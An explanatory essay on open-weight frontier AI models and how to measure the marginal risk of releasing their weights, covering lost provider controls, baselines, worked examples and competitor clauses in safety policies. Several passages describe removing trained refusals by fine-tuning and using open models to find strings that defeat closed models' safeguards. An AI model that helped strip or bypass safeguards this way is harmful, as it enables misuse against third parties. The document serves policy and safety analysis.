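# Open-Weight Frontier AI Models and Marginal Risk

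## What publishing a model's weights changes

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, alter and run on computers they choose. With the best-known AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and people use it through an app or a paid connection. As of late 2026, several companies, most of them Chinese, publish open-weight models that come close to the best closed ones. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much danger these releases add, and much of the disagreement is about what to compare a release with.

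### Weights, APIs and fine-tuning

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and the largest models have trillions of them. During training, a program runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The final weights hold everything the model has learned, so someone who has them and freely available software to run them has, for practical purposes, the model.

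The developer of a closed model does not release its weights. Customers use the model through an app, or through an API that lets their own programs send it requests and receive answers. In both cases the model runs on the provider's computers.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own notes so that it writes drafts in the house format. This costs very little compared with the original training, which runs to hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Methods such as low-rank adaptation reduce the cost further by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

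People often call downloadable models "open source", usually wrongly. Open source software comes with its source code and a licence that sets few conditions on using or changing it. Most developers of downloadable models publish the weights but withhold the training data and training code, and some add licence terms that restrict use, as Meta does with its Llama models. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article by Gu Yekai in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, likewise explains that "open source" in AI mostly means open weights. The difference matters to researchers, who cannot check what a model learned from without its training data, but it matters much less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and change its behaviour.

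### What a provider gives up

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the important boundary at the point where the weights become downloadable. Before then, a developer can update its filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down. Afterwards, it loses these controls over copies that other people hold, although the controls fail in different ways and one of them mostly still works.

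| Control | On a closed model | After the weights are public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering the training data | The developer removes dangerous material before training, so the model learns little of it | Largely survives; a user has to teach the model what it lacks |
| Trained refusals | Fine-tuning makes the model decline harmful requests | Come with the download, but users can train them away |
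| Input and output filters | Separate software screens requests and answers | Work only if whoever runs the model keeps them on |
| Monitoring | The provider looks for signs of misuse in the traffic | Ends for every copy the developer does not host |
| Account bans and rate limits | The provider blocks or slows a suspicious user | Apply only to the developer's own app and API |
| Later fixes | The provider updates the model for everyone at once | The developer can offer a new version, which users may ignore |
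| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off | Existing copies go on working |

A few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo the refusals that current methods train into a model's weights, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a survey of available defences by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Filters that a developer ships alongside the weights are weaker still, because users can leave them off. The institute's researchers still see some value in shipping these filters, because they reduce accidental harm, stop people with little technical skill, and give companies that build products on the model a starting point.

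Filtering the training data can keep a model from learning a dangerous skill, so fine-tuning has to teach the skill from scratch rather than restore one that refusals were hiding. In joint work with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. This is probably the most encouraging result in this area, but filters make mistakes on web-scale data, and Bengio and colleagues warn that filtering may also remove useful abilities. Developers who report filtering their data have published few details of how they do it. It is also harder to see how filtering would deal with hacking, because a model needs much of the same skill to write software, which is what most customers are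 paying for.

Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who try to get past closed models' safeguards also still succeed at a high rate. A closed provider's advantage is that it can notice some of these attempts and respond to them.

### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer that regrets releasing a model can have the files taken down from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier for many casual misusers. But removal doesn't affect copies that people have already made, and copying is quick. Runpod, a company that rents out computers, tells customers to expect a download of 20 to 30 minutes for Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models. Many people could therefore copy a model that is online for only an afternoon.

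Taking down a model's weights slows their spread but does not reverse it. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer could also publish a safer replacement, so that the withdrawn version goes out of date sooner. This seems likely to work on ordinary users, who want the newest model anyway, but not on someone who wants the dangerous version and so has reason to keep the old files.

Flaws are harder to fix once a model's weights are published. When the provider of a closed model learns of a trick that defeats its safeguards, it changes the software on its own servers and every user gets the change. The developer of an open-weight model can't make users switch to a corrected version, and products built on the old weights keep the flaws until the companies behind them switch. Publishing a model's weights can also make closed models less secure. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers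 may use an open-weight model to look for vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, which avoids the monitoring that would otherwise make the search harder.

A closed model's weights can also be stolen or leaked, which would be just as permanent as publishing them. As of December 2025, no case of stolen weights had been publicly confirmed, but security varied across the industry, and Bengio and colleagues judged that it might not withstand the most capable attackers.

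### Between open and closed

Bengio and colleagues place the options for releasing a model on a seven-step scale, from models that no outsider can access to models published with all their data and code for any use. Three of the options in between matter here because each gives outsiders some of what they would get from the weights while the provider keeps some control.

A provider can restrict a model to vetted users. As Zhang describes, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of cybersecurity concerns and opened it to selected partners through its Project Glasswing programme. This vetting requires the provider to find out who its customers are, much as banks do.

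Far more people can use a model through a monitored API. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that the provider of an API can identify users, limit how many requests they send and block them at any time. But customers have to send their data to someone else's machines, and the provider can change the model without telling them.

With hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples and the provider trains the model on its own computers, as OpenAI has offered for GPT-5. The customer never holds the weights, so the provider can inspect the examples, test the resulting model and close the account. The American start-up Thinking Machines Lab published the full weights of its model *Inkling* (2026) in July 2026, and it also sells fine-tuning of the model on its own platform, Tinker. It can apply these controls only to customers who use Tinker, because anyone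 who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model elsewhere.

Developers can also move through these forms in order, which the UK AI Security Institute recommends as a way to watch for trouble before the last, irreversible step. Some already do something that looks similar. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced its newest model in October 2026 in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, made it available at once through its app and API, and promised the weights by 4 November. They were on Hugging Face by the 5th, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone used the interval to look for misuse. Moonshot gave a technical reason for a similar gap before it published the earlier Kimi K3, saying it was working with the companies and volunteers who would run the model, so that the launch would go smoothly.

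### Who publishes near-frontier weights

Most of the strongest open-weight models in late 2026 come from four Chinese developers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), an opinion piece arguing for more American releases, lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Moonshot has since added K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with substantial further training.

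Alibaba publishes models in a wide range of sizes. According to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, it released a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, in August, and developers have built more than 170,000 variants on the Qwen family by Hugging Face's count. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) described a preview of a much larger Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion weights, which Alibaba promised to publish.

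American developers also release open-weight models, though theirs are a little further from the frontier. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Constantin (2026) reports in *Thinking Machines Inkling* that Thinking Machines built Inkling for firms to fine-tune and admits that it is not the best model available.

"Near-frontier" is a fair description of the best of these models. Moonshot AI conceded in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

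### What the largest models need

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but running it is difficult because it needs so much memory. The model has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot stores most of them in a compressed format that uses four bits, or half a byte, per weight. At that size, the weights would take about 1.4 terabytes; the actual files take about 1.56 terabytes, according to Lambda, another company that rents out computers. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that its weights are divided into many blocks and each step of the calculation uses only a few of them, in this case 16 out of 896. This saves a great deal of computation but much less memory, because any block might be needed next.

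*Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the maintainers of vLLM, free software for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on one server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen B200s. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so it should need similar hardware. Few individuals own such machines, but they can rent them, and vLLM's maintainers have published the command that starts the model. Runpod charges $71.92 an hour for eight B300s, or roughly $1,700 a day. That is cheap for a company, a university laboratory or an organised criminal group, but expensive for someone acting alone out of curiosity or spite.

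Solaiman and colleagues argue that available weights are not always usable, and that cost can deter malicious users as well as honest ones. Cost can also deter people from altering a model. By their figures, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model of 2024, needed at least 810 gigabytes of memory to load at its original precision and 3.25 terabytes to fine-tune in full. Stripping a very large model of its refusals through full fine-tuning is therefore harder than running it, but low-rank adaptation removes much of that burden. Only one person has to do the work, because they can upload the altered weights for everyone else, at least until the hosting site takes them down.

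Cost is also a smaller barrier than it appears from the largest models, for two reasons. First, any company with the hardware can host an open-weight model and sell access by the request, so users don't need to rent a server. The host can choose whether to monitor its customers, and the original developer has no say. Second, smaller models keep improving. At four bits per weight, Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end gaming card, and gpt-oss-120b takes up about 60, which fits on one data-centre chip of a kind that Solaiman and colleagues priced at about $25,000 in early 2025. Far more people can therefore cause harm that requires only a small model than harm that requires a model of K3's size.

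### The harms in dispute

The argument over open weights is mainly about three kinds of misuse. A capable model might help someone find weaknesses in software and break into computer systems, or help someone without the usual training make a biological weapon. Developers' safety policies mostly concern these two, along with chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. The third is making sexual images of real people without their consent, which involves image generators more than language models and is already common enough to have documented victims. Solaiman and colleagues describe apps that put a simple interface on an image model for this purpose, and whose users and victims have both included minors.

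None of these harms depends on open-weight models alone. Attackers already have search engines, textbooks, ordinary hacking tools, closed models whose safeguards they can sometimes get around, and every open-weight model already published. Marginal risk is the additional harm to expect if a developer publishes a particular model, compared with not publishing it. Even a dangerous model can add little risk if people who mean harm could do nearly as much without it. Publishing a model no more capable than a closed rival can still add a lot of risk if the rival's safeguards were stopping those people.

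## How marginal risk is defined, and what a release is compared with

Marginal risk is the difference in expected harm with and without a release, whereas absolute risk is the total expected harm, regardless of whose model causes it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. An evaluator can compare two tools without knowing how many people want to build a weapon.

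The idea of marginal risk predates the debate over open-weight models. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to stop them. They argued that the answer depends partly on "counterfactual possession", or how likely each side is to get the same knowledge anyway. For example, if a government that runs disinformation campaigns already employs researchers who could build a text generator, a published paper on text generators helps it little.

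Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) applied the same reasoning to model weights in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*. They wrote that the critical question was the marginal risk of open models relative to closed models or existing technology, and that evidence of this risk was limited. A few months later, many of the same researchers developed a procedure for assessing it.

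### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, started from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of writing down who might attack a system and how. They ask anyone who analyses a misuse of open-weight models to do six things:

1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is, because a lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and budgets.
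2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, or laws against distributing certain images.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a virus adds little, and so does a scam email that a spam filter would catch whoever wrote it.
5. Ask how easy the new risk is to defend against. Defences change in response to a threat, and defenders can use the models too.
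6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

In step 4, Kapoor and colleagues allow the baseline to be either the world as it is or a more restricted release, such as offering the same model through an API. An analyst who chooses the restricted release has to check how well the API's safeguards work.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two cases and reached opposite results. One was the automated search for flaws in software. Attackers already had free tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and defenders could run the same tools on their own code first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open-weight models. They also doubted that a closed provider could spot the misuse, since a security team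 and a criminal may ask the same question about the same code. They judged the marginal risk to be low, assuming that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools.

The other case was fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop and face-swapping programs already existed, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But people could fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, and once someone shared that model, others could use it without any skill, in many cases on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk here and no easy defence, although they thought platforms could act against the tailored models and the images.

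The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024, when Llama 2 was still a leading open-weight model, and applying it to Kimi K3 would be a mistake. Developers can also now choose whether to satisfy the assumption behind it. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos gave selected partners early access. When a developer publishes weights without such a stage, attackers and defenders get the model on the same day.

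### What earlier studies had left out

A summary the same researchers wrote for Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, shows why a procedure was needed. They call an MIT study a cautionary tale because it analysed the risks of open-weight models without comparing them with closed models or web search. To see how common this problem was, Kapoor and colleagues picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and scored each study on all six steps.

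| Misuse | Existing risk described | Evidence of marginal risk | What Kapoor and colleagues found missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised scam emails | Partly | None | Whether the emails get past the filters in mail services and operating systems |
| Malware | No | None | A comparison with web search or with closed models |
| Disinformation | Partly | None | The cost of spreading the text, which is probably larger than the cost of writing it |
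| Biological weapons | No | None | A comparison with what is on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partly | Partial | Much direct comparison with closed models or other technology |
| Sexual images without consent | Partly | Partial | A comparison with closed models and with Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse images | Yes | Clear | Nothing |

Six of the seven studies identified the threat clearly, but only one, by Thiel and colleagues, also covered the existing risk, the existing defences and how easy it would be to defend against new risks. They first measured the existing risk and found that less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They then traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, and explained why watermarks and monitoring did little once people had the weights.

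This small exercise supports a modest conclusion. A study could qualify without trying to compare open models with anything, and Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed. But such an analysis can't establish on its own whether open-weight models increased the risk. The paper's 25 authors include employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host open-weight models.

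As its authors acknowledge, the framework covers only risks that somebody has already thought of, and it has no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or to count what the world loses if the developer withholds the model. A developer can therefore complete all six steps and still not know whether to release the model.

### The case for keeping some models closed

The malware score in the table is for *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues. They were concerned with models that match or exceed people at a broad range of mental work, and that could therefore help someone cause mass casualties or disable critical infrastructure. They expected such models soon, and argued that the risks of opening some of them may outweigh the benefits, "at least initially", though society might later build defences that make the same models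 safe to publish. They did not aim to measure the effect of existing models, and they say in a footnote that they do not claim any existing model is too risky to open.

Seger and colleagues base much of their case on a comparison with ordinary software, which they take from Shevlane and Dafoe. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers, because the attackers would probably have found it anyway, a patch normally removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to everyone. With an AI model, developers often can't locate the source of a fault, and their fixes tend to be partial. Some users will also avoid safety updates, because these often remove something the model could do. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative, since the balance will differ between models and uses.

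Seger and colleagues also avoid the word "frontier" because the frontier moves, and a model that has fallen behind it still has the capabilities that made it dangerous. They depart from the marginal risk argument as developers often use it, because they don't think the existence of a better model elsewhere settles whether a weaker one is safe to release.

The two papers conflict less than their reputations suggest. Kapoor and colleagues found that nobody had shown much added harm from the models of early 2024, except in the case of sexual images. Seger and colleagues thought that later models could add a great deal of harm. Both claims can be true, since they concern different models. The papers also tend to use different baselines. Seger and colleagues mostly compare publishing a model with offering it through an API, while Kapoor and colleagues give more attention to the web searches and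 older tools that people already have. They disagree mainly about what to do while the evidence is missing.

### The formula

To calculate the marginal risk of a release, divide the possible attackers into groups. For each group, take the chance that it causes the harm if the developer publishes, subtract the chance that it causes the harm if the developer doesn't, and multiply by how bad the harm would be. Then add up the groups:

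marginal risk = (p₁ − q₁) × s₁ + (p₂ − q₂) × s₂ + … + (pₙ − qₙ) × sₙ

Here p is a group's chance of causing the harm with the release, q is its chance without the release, and s is the severity, in deaths, money or some other unit. The baseline is everything that goes into q. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar procedure for language models in general. It first estimates each step of an attack without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert opinion, and then works out how much the models add.

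The groups matter because a release affects them very differently. A new model makes little difference to a state weapons laboratory, which is likely to succeed without it, or to an unskilled teenager, who is almost certain to fail even with it. Most of the added risk probably comes from people in between, who have some skill but lack something the model supplies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of an AI developer. The framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out that the groups affect one another, since p for ordinary users depends on whether a professional team uploads a version without safeguards.

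A term in the sum can be negative. If the release helps defenders fix more security flaws than attackers find, p is lower than q and the release makes people safer. The formula also has to count harm that people do with other models as a result of the release. For example, Seger and colleagues cite researchers who used two open-weight models to find strings of characters that defeated the safeguards of the closed models behind ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

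Marginal risk should be expressed as an absolute amount, not a percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains why with an example: 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. A developer could truthfully report that its model raises some risk "by only 5%" even if that meant thousands of deaths.

### The possible baselines

The lowest baseline in common use is search engines alone, where q is what people could do with the internet, textbooks and their own skill. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a pre-AI baseline, as opposed to a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. The pre-AI comparison measures how much AI as a whole has changed the danger, and because the baseline stays fixed, evaluators can compare results from different years. But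 it blames one release for everything that earlier models made possible.

Older open-weight models are the most durable part of any post-AI baseline, because nobody can withdraw them. Many have also had their refusals removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. When OpenAI prepared to publish gpt-oss, its researchers compared the model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, as well as with closed models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that they gave such comparisons more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases, because a developer can do so little after releasing an open-weight model.

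Closed models are harder to place in the baseline because the help an attacker gets from one depends on its safeguards. If the safeguards hold, the attacker gets only the help that innocent-looking questions can extract, and the baseline stays close to what search engines provide. If they often fail, the baseline rises towards the closed model's full ability, which is usually greater than that of any open-weight model. It stays below that level because the attacker has to spend time evading the safeguards and risks losing the account or attracting the police. A later section covers experiments on how often safeguards fail.

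A closed model limited to vetted users should barely count toward the baseline. Even if it is the most capable model in the world, an attacker who can't log in gains nothing from it, so the baseline for that attacker is the best alternative they can access. "Our model is weaker than the best closed model" is therefore a poor argument for release when the best closed model is available only to vetted users.

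The last possible baseline is the set of models that rivals are expected to release soon. If another developer is about to publish an equally capable model, withholding a model may do little except delay when that capability becomes openly available. The value of that delay is a separate question. But the rival's release is a forecast, and the rival may be making the same forecast about the first developer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

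An exchange in the comments on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that this baseline can give strange results. One participant reasons that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another objects with an example in which three developers are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2% with all three developers and 96% with two, so each developer's marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points, and each could honestly say that stopping alone would achieve little. The three marginal risks add up to less than 10 points, although the three developers together are responsible for all 99.2.

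### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people attempt the same kind of attack, each successful attack does the same damage, and a developer is about to publish a new open-weight model.

| Tool the attackers use | Chance of success | Successes among 1,000 | Successes the new model adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search engines | 1.0% | 10 | 10 |
| Closed model with safeguards | 1.2% | 12 | 8 |
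| Older open-weight model | 1.5% | 15 | 5 |
| New open-weight model | 2.0% | 20 | |

The release adds 10, 8 or 5 successful attacks, depending on which row is the baseline, though the new model is equally capable in each case. A critic could report that the release doubles the number of successes, while the developer could report an increase of half a percentage point.

If attackers already use the best tool they can get, the release's marginal risk is 5 additional successful attacks. Without the release, all 1,000 attackers would use the older open-weight model, and 15 would succeed. With the release, they would switch to the new model, and 20 would succeed. Comparing the release with a search engine gives 10 additional successes, but 5 of those would happen even without the release.

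But people don't always use the best tool, which can raise or lower the figure. Suppose that 400 of the attackers use the older open-weight model and 600 use only a search engine. Without the release, 6 from each group succeed, for a total of 12. If publicity leads everyone to adopt the new model, 20 succeed, so the release adds 8. If only the 400 who already use open-weight models switch, 14 succeed, so it adds 2. Laboratory tests of the model can't show which case will occur, because the cases differ only in what attackers do.

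The baseline can also change after the release. Suppose the attackers can bypass the safeguards of a stronger closed model and succeed with it in 19 of 1,000 attempts. The new open-weight model, with 20 successes, then adds only 1. If the closed provider repairs its safeguards a month later, the attackers would have had to return to the older open-weight model and its 15 successes without the release, so the release then adds 5. The developer measured the baseline correctly at the time of release, but it can't take the model back when the baseline falls.

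The added harm is the number of extra successes multiplied by the severity of each. Five extra successes that each cost victims $10,000 add $50,000 of harm, and the benefits of a good free model could easily be greater. If each success kills a thousand people instead, the same five add 5,000 deaths.

### When the argument works

The marginal risk argument is sound when the attackers who matter can already get something nearly as good as the released model, and will still be able to get it later. An older open-weight model with its refusals removed meets both conditions. So does public information, if information is what the attackers lack. A closed model with a known flaw in its safeguards meets only the first, because the provider may fix the flaw.

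"Nearly as good" has to be judged on the harm in question, because two models with the same overall score on general tests can differ a great deal in how well they find software flaws or troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. It also has to take into account how attackers could modify the model. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, even if the published version refuses. The same standard should then apply to the older models in the baseline, since attackers can fine-tune those as well. OpenAI's researchers ran the rival open-weight models without this extra training. That probably made the gap between gpt-oss and its rivals look larger than it was, which is safer than understating it.

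Even a correct calculation of marginal risk measures only what a developer's own decision changes. In the worked example, a government deciding how much to spend on defence needs to plan for all 20 attacks, and knowing that one company added only 5 of them doesn't help it much.

### When the baseline is chosen to suit the conclusion

Someone can make a release look dangerous by comparing it with a search engine, or harmless by comparing it with the most capable model anywhere, regardless of who can use that model. The test results can be accurate in both cases, so a reader who looks only at them won't notice the effect of the comparison.

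*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies use different baselines, including human performance. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* adds that they don't consistently specify which one they mean. A company whose policy doesn't commit it to a baseline in advance can run the tests first and pick the comparison afterwards.

Some policies include competitors' models in the baseline. GovAI reports that several companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks, allow them to weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company use marginal risk relative to competitors to justify deploying a model, and marks the company down for it.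 GovAI thinks measuring marginal risk is sensible in general. Under clauses like these, however, the least careful competitor sets the standard for every company whose policy contains one.

A developer's own earlier releases raise a similar problem, because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes, it is often unclear whether the baseline should include them. If it does, each release makes the next easier to justify, and small increases in risk can add up to a large one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope and rejects comparison with every model already available, because many of those lack adequate safeguards and can already cause significant harm. But if attackers have the unsafe models, leaving them out of the baseline gives the wrong estimate of the risk that one release adds. The objection is stronger as an argument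 against using marginal risk as the only test.

Most of these problems are fairly easy to fix. A developer can name its baseline before running the tests, say which attackers could use each tool in that baseline, and publish side-by-side comparisons with search engines and the best accessible model. Few evaluations come close to this. Tse and colleagues, who favour the marginal approach, concede that most current evaluations still don't systematically measure models against baselines.

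### Who has to prove it

If nobody has properly measured a release's marginal risk, the developer either goes ahead until someone shows that the release is dangerous or waits until it can show that the release is safe enough. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma," because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

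Kapoor and colleagues put most of the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They recommend funding research first, and considering further intervention if it shows that the marginal risk of a particular misuse is significant. They worry about rules that would make developers responsible for how other people use a model. The developer of an open-weight model can neither see nor stop that use, so such a rule could in practice forbid publishing weights even if it looks neutral.

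Seger and colleagues argue that before publishing a highly capable model, a developer should let testers fine-tune it and try to misuse it. If the testers find significant threats that the benefits don't outweigh, the developer should share the model another way. Where the stakes are high enough, Seger and colleagues want governments to enforce this. They accept that companies might use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors.

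For severe harms, the second position seems stronger, mainly because only the developer has the weights before release, so only the developer can test the model or let others test it. The developer can also correct a mistaken delay by releasing the model later, but it cannot recall weights it has already published. Evidence of harm is also slow to arrive. Casper and colleagues, including both Seger and Bommasani, note that the use of open-weight models is so scattered that researchers find it hard to track their spread and effects, so a rule that waits for proof of harm would favour the releases whose effects are hardest to see.

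The case for requiring developers to prove that a release is safe is weaker for harms that are limited and familiar. No developer can prove that a model will never help anyone write a scam email, and demanding such proof would stop all releases. It makes more sense to require stronger proof for more severe harms. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) takes a similar graded approach. The company says it will assess both the model and how ready the world is for it, choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and move towards openness in stages.

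Tse and colleagues also grade the burden, but by how a release compares with the best closed models. A release that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs lighter measures. This is easy to apply and saves small developers a lot of work, but it relies on the best closed models being a fair measure of what attackers can already use. If those models are available only to vetted users, or have safeguards that mostly hold, a release well below them can still be the best tool attackers have had.

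Someone also has to decide how much added risk is acceptable, because measurement alone can't determine that. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) says that in principle regulators should make this decision through a democratic process, as in other industries that can do great harm. The paper found that no AI developer had stated a tolerable level of risk in terms of probability and severity. Developers were still setting one implicitly through the protections they chose, but outsiders mostly couldn't tell what it was.

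## How small increases add up, and what a delay is worth

A limit on marginal risk applies to one release at a time, so it does not limit total risk. In a hypothetical example, a government accepts any open-weight release that adds no more than 5 successful attacks a year. Attackers start at 15 a year, using the best model they can download. Five developers then publish slightly better models, one after another, and each release adds 4 attacks a year. Every release is within the limit, but the total rises to 35 a year.

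| Release | Successes a year before | Successes a year after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 19 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 | 23 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 23 | 27 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 27 | 31 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 31 | 35 | 4 | 20 |

Every release is within the limit, yet the total rises from 15 to 35. Each developer correctly compares its model with the best one already available, but the limit starts again from zero each time. A developer that went straight from the original model to the fifth would add 20 and exceed the limit, so the rule also favours reaching a dangerous capability in small steps.

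Noisy tests make a gradual rise in risk harder to notice. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss, reports that some of its results are uncertain by several percentage points. A model can therefore be slightly more dangerous than its predecessor without the tests showing it, and several such increases could add up to a large one that no single comparison detected. The paper warns that a series of releases could push open-weight models to dangerous levels "even without any clear step change improvements," and recommends weighing absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk.

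Both sources warn about what could happen, and neither measures how far it has happened already. But developers' stated reasons for their releases fit the pattern. In August 2025, OpenAI justified gpt-oss partly by comparing it with the open-weight models of that summer. In 2026, Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, a baseline that a further year of releases had raised. Both conclusions may well be right. In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say OpenAI's approach looks sensible but is based on a "moving target." That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which also checked gpt-oss against a fixed danger level in its own safety policy.

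### Two developers at once

If two developers release models at the same time, the marginal risk of each can be zero. Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models, and publishing either one would raise the number of successful attacks from 15 to 25 a year.

| | B withholds | B publishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A withholds | 15 | 25 |
| A publishes | 25 | 25 |

If developer B is going to publish its model, developer A can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk, and B can say the same if A is going to publish. Together, the two releases add 10. With a limit of 5, either model would fail if its developer published alone, but both pass if both developers publish.

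Each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A expects B to publish, withholding achieves nothing. If A expects B to wait, publishing adds 10 successful attacks, so A has a good reason to wait too. Neither can easily check the other's plans, and a company that wants to publish for commercial reasons has a motive to believe its rival will. Near-simultaneous releases happen. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, and Özcan and colleagues note that neither presented comparable safety evaluations.

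In practice, the second model usually adds at least some risk. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they compared models only by their test scores, although one model may be easier to fine-tune or run than another. If B's model runs on a gaming card and A's needs a server, B's release can give many more people the capability even if the scores are identical.

### Clauses about rival releases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one of the safety policies with a clause about competitors. It sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. "High" capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" capability creates a new kind of route. If another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it sets three conditions:

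- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm."
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but still used it to classify its Astra model in September 2026.

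The condition about overall risk is another test of marginal risk. Once a rival's unsafe system is available, loosening the safeguards on a similar one may add little risk, and the next company can then reason the same way. The condition about staying more protective, however, prevents one kind of race. If two companies each promise to be stricter than the other, they cannot keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, so the weakest safeguards will be those of a developer that has made no such promise.

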